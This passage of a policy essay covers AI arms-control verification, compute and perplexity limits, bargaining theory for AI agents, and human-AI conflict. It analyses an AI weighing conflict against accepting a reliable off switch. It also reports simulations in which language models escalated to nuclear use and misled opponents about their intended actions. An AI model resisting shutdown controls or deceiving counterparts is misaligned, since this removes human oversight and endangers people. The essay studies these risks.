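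Plan A needs technology that doesn't fully exist yet. The same post estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, which is faster than Harack and colleagues expect for comparable rules. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report the plan's estimates that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

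Supporters of the two plans disagree about how long any deal could last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, doubts that Plan A would succeed as written, because he thinks researchers working with AI would probably settle on wrong answers about how to make it safe. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which includes Soares's response, also records the Plan A team's sympathy for a halt, but also their expectation that it would be unstable. The histories of New START and the Iran agreement partly support that expectation, since political relations changed faster than either agreement's timetable.

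One critic of the AI Futures Project scenario objects that Plan A explains how governments would see what everyone is doing but not how they would decide on a response. If inspectors find an unexplained 3 percent of power use and the two governments argue for two months over whether it is a violation, the dispute uses up two months of warning time.

### Would a growing stock of chips make a breakout faster?

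Suppose A ends the deal openly and uses every chip in its licensed data centres to build better AI. By then, Plan A would have greatly increased the number of those chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. Gan's model of a pause has the same problem, since chips accumulate while research is stopped.

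In the Plan A scenario, the world's AI computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. This growth could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Davidson uses an estimate that ten times as much computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project's later post on further research gives a best guess of six times as fast, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken one year in 2030.

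| Speed-up for ten times the computing power | Length if the deal fails in 2033 | Length if the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column extends the estimate over a ten-thousandfold increase, but something else, such as the time experiments take, would probably slow research before then. Any one country would also control only part of the total. But even the 2033 figures are alarming compared with the Iran agreement, under which inspectors could have to wait 24 days to enter one building.

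Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computers quickly, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. This is close to the MAIM proposal, except that the two sides would agree to it in advance.

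Davidson doubts that missile strikes on a cheater's data centres would enforce the deal. Detection might take days, and the cheater could copy its models elsewhere before the missiles arrived. Davidson worries most that the cheated state would not strike at all. The fear of retaliation that stops states from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage a state from enforcing the deal, because the cheater would destroy that state's data centres in return.

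The plan's allocation of computing power makes this worse for China. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. Each would also store some chips safe from attack, in proportion to its share before the deal, which was 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. If each destroyed the other's active data centres, only the stored chips would remain, and China would drop from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

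Davidson leans towards the reverse, at least at first, with no more chips being added and software allowed to improve slowly. If that goes badly, governments can allow more chips later, whereas they would struggle to persuade anyone to demolish data centres worth trillions of dollars. The AI Futures Project takes the criticism seriously and suggests working out a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

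Slower chip growth also has a drawback, because improved software can leak to a hidden project, while chips mostly can't. A large legal stock of chips therefore gives more warning of secret cheating but less warning of an open breakdown. New START and the Iran agreement both ended openly, so negotiators have good reason to worry at least as much about a breakdown as about a secret site.

### What should an agreement count?

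Both plans rely on measures of computing power, but McCandlish's figure suggests that a fixed limit on training operations could miss much important AI development. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November 2026, based on perplexity. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. For example, if a model gives the correct piece a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/4 the second, its average loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

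*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they understand and can monitor their models better. He did not say where the first limit should be. The article gives a perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures must be its logarithm, the loss.

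On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting operations because it improves when a developer makes the first stage of training more efficient. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a member of METR who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

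Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three objections to a limit based on loss. Such a limit would miss much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers could easily game it. It would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply.

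Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress a limit would miss. It compares downloadable reasoning models whose first stage of training reached the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a strict limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since developers facing a limit would work harder on everything it leaves out.

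Inspectors can count chips before training begins, but they can measure a model's loss only once training is under way. Companies can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, though inspectors would have to trust the forecast or repeat it. A chip count therefore gives earlier warning, but loss is a better indicator of what the finished model can do. An agreement could use chip counts to decide where inspectors look and loss to decide whether training may continue.

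Another option is to measure what the chips are used for. IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research, the activity that could speed up progress most. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers. Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want companies to publish verified figures on how they divide their computing power. These measures address the danger that Kaplan and Plan A both describe more directly, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use on the same chips, and Harack and colleagues think nobody can verify that distinction today.

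Voluntary disclosure has already made the buildup a little more visible. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. But these figures don't come from inspectors, and a government planning to cheat would not publish its own.

### Where the United States and China stand

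American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. The channel that the two countries' presidents ordered in May 2026 gives officials a place to discuss AI, but the countries are still far from a treaty with chip counts and inspectors.

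The American government has shown interest in verification but not in a strong international regulator. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. His proposal did not cover verifying an agreement on AI itself. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

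Neither plan necessarily conflicts with that position. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and others would verify the results, while the halt would start with a council of only the United States and China. But the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors or equipment into its data centres. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this.

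Negotiations could take longer than the technology allows. The START talks began in 1982 and produced a treaty nine years later, but in the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing. The Iran talks suggest a faster approach, which is to start with an interim deal. In November 2013, negotiators agreed to one that froze much of Iran's programme and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants, and they finished the full agreement 20 months later. An interim AI deal could begin with declared data centres, chip counts and interviews while engineers built the rest of the inspection system.

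## What changes when AI systems are themselves the parties?

Under Plan A or a halt, governments would bargain over AI. They may later hand some of the bargaining to AI systems, which would then act for rival principals, meaning the people or institutions whose instructions they follow. AI systems could also bargain with one another for their own ends, or come into conflict with people. Private information and the commitment problem could block a deal in any of these situations. But software differs from a government in ways that affect both problems. Its owner can copy it, a rival can in principle read it, and an update can make it much more capable overnight.

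### Why very capable agents might still fight

Advanced AI systems might be good at finding deals, and so might avoid wars that leave both sides worse off. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing such wars, drawing on international relations, game theory and machine learning. Clifton's later essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, goes through the possible causes. It assumes agents that maximise expected utility, which means they always choose the option with the best average result by their own standards.

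Two of the causes come from Fearon, and Clifton adds miscoordination, in which the two sides make incompatible commitments even though there is a deal both prefer to fighting. Suppose two AI systems are dividing something worth 1, and each must commit itself before it knows what the other has done. Each can hold out for 0.7 or be ready to settle for less. If both are ready to settle, they get 0.5 each. If only one holds out, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both hold out, they fight, for an expected 0.2 each. Holding out is better if the other side's chance of holding out is below two thirds. If each thinks that chance is one half, both hold out and they fight, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is and trusts the other's promises.

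Firmer commitments don't solve this problem, and Clifton warns that the ability to make them could encourage agents to make more threats. A partial remedy is to commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if the first commitments clash. Another is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to threats against something of little value just as it would to threats against what its principal cares about. A rival that threatened the surrogate and followed through would then do little harm.

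Clifton thinks the danger may be greatest early on, when AI systems can already start a destructive conflict but can't yet prove their intentions to one another. An AI system could design a more transparent successor, but if that took a long time, it might fall behind a rival that skipped this step. A fast race would therefore leave AI systems less time to become trustworthy and governments less time to negotiate.

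Training could also produce agents that care too little about the losses from fighting. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting the others. Suppose two agents are dividing something worth 1, have even odds of winning a war over it, and would each lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. If each cares only about its own gains, both would accept any deal that gives the first agent between 0.4 and 0.6. If each counts a loss of 1 for its rival as a gain of 0.5 for itself, that range shrinks to about 0.47–0.53. If each values its rival's loss as much as its own gain, only an even split is left.

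An AI system that faithfully tries to do what its principal wants avoids only some of these dangers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that such a system could still enter a conflict its principal would not endorse. It might be bad at cooperating, or misjudge how much risk of war its principal would accept for a better deal. It could ask its principal, but that would slow its response. If two systems exchange offers within seconds and a cabinet needs a day to answer a question, a government that insists on being consulted may worry about losing out to one that doesn't.

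### Agents that can read each other's code

The sabotage game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, but either could get 4 by being the only one to sabotage. When they play once, both therefore choose sabotage and get 2 each.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found a way to get cooperation in a single round. Each side hands its decision to a computer program, and each program can read the text of the other. Suppose both sides submit the following program:

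*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs hold back from sabotage and each side gets a payoff of 3. If one side submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so the original program chooses sabotage and the side that switched gets at most 2. Neither side can gain by switching, so both can safely cooperate without a court to enforce the deal or a later round in which to retaliate.

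Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others did their best to hurt it. Such programs could help with the commitment problem. In the data centre example, B couldn't trust A to keep taking only half once the site was running. If an AI system made A's decisions, B could read its code and see that it would keep taking half. But the system would have to stay in charge after the shift, which is when A's government would gain most from replacing it.

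The original program is also brittle, since a single extra space in one text would make both sides defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical. A simpler method, which Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, has each program simulate the other. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which keeps the simulations from going on forever, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. If that probability is 5 percent, a side that always chose sabotage against such a program would get 2.1 on average, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs relying on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random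 numbers.

All of this assumes that the code each side discloses is the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's setting, one shared computer runs both programs, so neither side can show one program and use another. Rival governments have no such computer, so B would have to check that the system A disclosed really makes A's decisions, that nobody can overrule it, and that A won't replace it later. Inspectors would need much the same access as they would to verify an agreement on AI training, and the same tools, which are still unfinished.

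Reading the code may not help much either, because an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can scan them for a rule such as "cooperate if the other side does". *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment (2025)* notes that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Tennenholtz's result is best read as a proof that transparent agents could solve a problem that states can't, rather than as a description of agents anyone can build today.

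### Revealing a secret only to an agent that can't exploit it

Tennenholtz's players know each other's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask whether programs could also overcome private information. In their example, two countries are on the brink of war over territory. Country B has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival doesn't know how strong B's army is.

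Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong. A strong B would win a war with probability 0.8, and a weak B with probability 0.4. A strong B will therefore accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, but a weak one will settle for 0.3. Offering 0.3 is worth 0.58 to A on average, while offering 0.7 is worth only 0.3. So A makes the low offer, and if B is strong, they fight.

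B could let inspectors see that its army is strong, but they would also discover the weak point. A wouldn't launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. If it knew where the weak point was, it would attack. A strong B can expect 0.7 from war, while after an inspection it could at best get an offer of 0.7 followed by a sneak attack. So it keeps the inspectors out, much as Coe and Vaynman would predict.

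In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B's program discloses everything, but only to a program that commits to disclose in return, accept an agreed split and leave the weak point alone. Against any other program, it discloses nothing and tries to leave the other side worse off for refusing. If B is strong, the agreed split could give B 0.8 and A 0.2. Both would do better than in a war, where A could expect only 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can always find an arrangement that wastes nothing and that neither has reason to abandon, whatever secrets they start with.

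The proof requires more than honest disclosure of the code. An agent must be able to prove its private information, so that a weak B can't pass for a strong one. The agents also need a common source of random numbers, and they have to settle on the same deal out of the many that would work. If they don't settle on the same one, their commitments could clash as Clifton describes.

A program's code might also give away the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed computer where they can inspect each other. The copies could report only what both had agreed to disclose, and the computer would erase itself if one tried to send out anything more. Like the jointly trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, the computer works only if both sides believe nobody has tampered with it.

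DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough for their scheme. Separately trained AI systems might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together on the design. Two companies in one country might do that, but American and Chinese military laboratories seem less likely to.

### Could people and AI systems reach a deal?

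In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have power roughly comparable to humanity's. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. The systems would not need their own government, because the conflict could also be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign.

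The two sides would probably disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between people and AI systems to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many assume that AI will never be more than an obedient tool. Suppose people are certain they would win, while the AI systems put their own chance at 30 percent. If each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, people will demand at least 0.9 of it and the AI systems at least 0.2. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both sides.

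Rapid improvement also creates a commitment problem. People can't rely on a deal with a system that may soon be far more powerful, so they have a reason to act while they are still ahead. Some of the likely disputes make this worse because they are over a source of power. Suppose an AI system would have a 40 percent chance of winning a conflict now, but only 10 percent after it accepts a reliable off switch. If winning is worth 1 to the system and fighting does it 0.1 of harm, it can expect 0.3 from fighting now and nothing from fighting later. People could promise it a share of 0.3 in return for accepting the switch, but afterwards they would have no need to keep the promise. If people instead granted the system a right to improve itself, the system would be the one with no need to keep its promises afterwards.

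Once a war started, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Human enemies often stop at lines that both recognise, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore has reason to limit the war only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Between human enemies, that confidence usually comes partly from both sides having civilians and cities to lose. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

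Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. Another is to give AI systems property and contract rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that without such rights, people and AI systems with conflicting goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling the other first. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would change little. But if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could trade, and both would lose that trade by fighting.

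In the sabotage game, trade might raise the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, which would still bring only 4. Peace would be stable as long as each side expected the other to keep it.

The argument is weakest where the power shift is largest. If an AI system could do everything more cheaply than people, it would gain less and less from trading with them. Owning property would also let it buy more computing power, which would speed up the shift. And its rights would depend on human courts and legislatures, which could take them away. Each side would therefore have to trust the other's promises while the other was stronger, first the AI system and later people.

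In principle, people could avoid the commitment problem more simply by not building stronger AI systems. This power shift is more like a weapons programme than the growth of a neighbour's economy, because people decide whether to cause it. Companies and states that are racing one another may find it hard to hold back, in which case a deal between people and AI systems would depend on those companies and states reaching a deal with each other.

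### Do AI systems have stable aims to bargain over?

A deal is worth making only with a party that will still want roughly the same things when the time comes to keep it. It is unclear whether today's AI systems will. One model runs as many separate copies with different instructions, and its developer can retrain or replace it within months. If one copy made a promise, it isn't obvious which other copies the promise would bind, or whether it would bind the next model.

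Goldstein thinks the exact make-up of the AI side matters less than the strategic situation, and intends the analysis to cover anything from one superintelligent agent to a union of different systems. But the analysis still assumes that the AI side has goals and pursues them consistently. Clifton makes the stronger assumption that agents maximise expected utility. If AI systems turn out to have no lasting aims, neither theory would describe them well. Such systems wouldn't necessarily be safer, because a rival couldn't predict them or rely on their word.

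Training might make AI systems more consistent, since developers want agents that can carry out long tasks. Simulated crises provide the best available evidence of how consistently today's models behave in a conflict, and they also show what advice the models might give a government.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of simulations with five models, all now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. Each model went through ten simulations from each of three starting situations: peace, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack.

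All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear de-escalation over the 14 turns. The countries they controlled also built up their armed forces, even in the peaceful scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, and its output once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. For GPT-3.5 in the peaceful scenario, that was about one nuclear action per simulation. The standard GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

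These differences suggest that training matters a lot. For most of the models, the starting situation mattered much less. GPT-3.5's average escalation score, for example, was 20.9 in the peaceful scenario and 21.9 after an invasion. Rivera and colleagues did not test deadlines or vary what each country knew about the others.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. In 21 crises totaling 329 turns, each of two nuclear-armed states was led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In the table, the percentages cover each model's 14 appearances, including games against itself, while the wins cover only games against other models.

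| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

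The rules of the game probably explain part of this. The side that escalates more gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game outright, so a model that plays to win has little reason to hold back. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models believed any concession would ruin their reputation. A version of the game that rewarded compromise would help distinguish between these explanations.

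GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight in games with one. If the appearances were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 330 tries. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a threat to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

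Even if the deadline caused the change, it did not test the effect of short warning. The models were told about the deadline from the start, and it did not force them to decide faster within a turn. It meant that a side losing on the last turn could not recover, which is closer to the motive for preventive war than to the pressure of having ten minutes to judge an alarm.

The models' stated reasoning also resembled that of the leaders in Levy's theory of preventive war. In every game with a rising and a declining power, Payne found reasoning about acting before the balance shifted. The scenario text weakens this evidence, because it described the opportunity as one that might not come again, and Claude's explanations of its choices repeated that wording.

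Hidden information affected the outcomes too. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and only that model knew this was an accident. These accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less extreme choice. Because every game hid accidents from the other side, Payne's results don't show whether the models would have fought less if both sides had known about them.

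The models also created uncertainty by misleading each other. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but once a crisis became more serious, it usually went further than it had said it would. Its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see this record. In one game, GPT-5.2 similarly held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

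This bears on whether models have stable aims, but it has two possible explanations. GPT-5.2 may have no settled attitude to nuclear weapons and react to how a prompt frames the situation. Or it may have had the same aims throughout, avoiding both defeat and all-out war, and a deadline left it no way to achieve them without nuclear weapons. Even in its most extreme choices, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Its behavior would have surprised a rival bargaining with it under either explanation.

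Simulations like these can't show how likely a real war is. The models faced no real losses, there were only 21 games, and companies replace their models every few months. Payne also points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Governments are more likely to use them as advisers, and Rivera and colleagues worry that officials would come to accept the advice with little thought. In an earlier comparison that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts during a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

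The games can reveal behaviour that other tests would miss. A government that had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it hardly ever uses nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (2026)* also covers decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons and about arms control, where an adviser's errors could cause harm for years.
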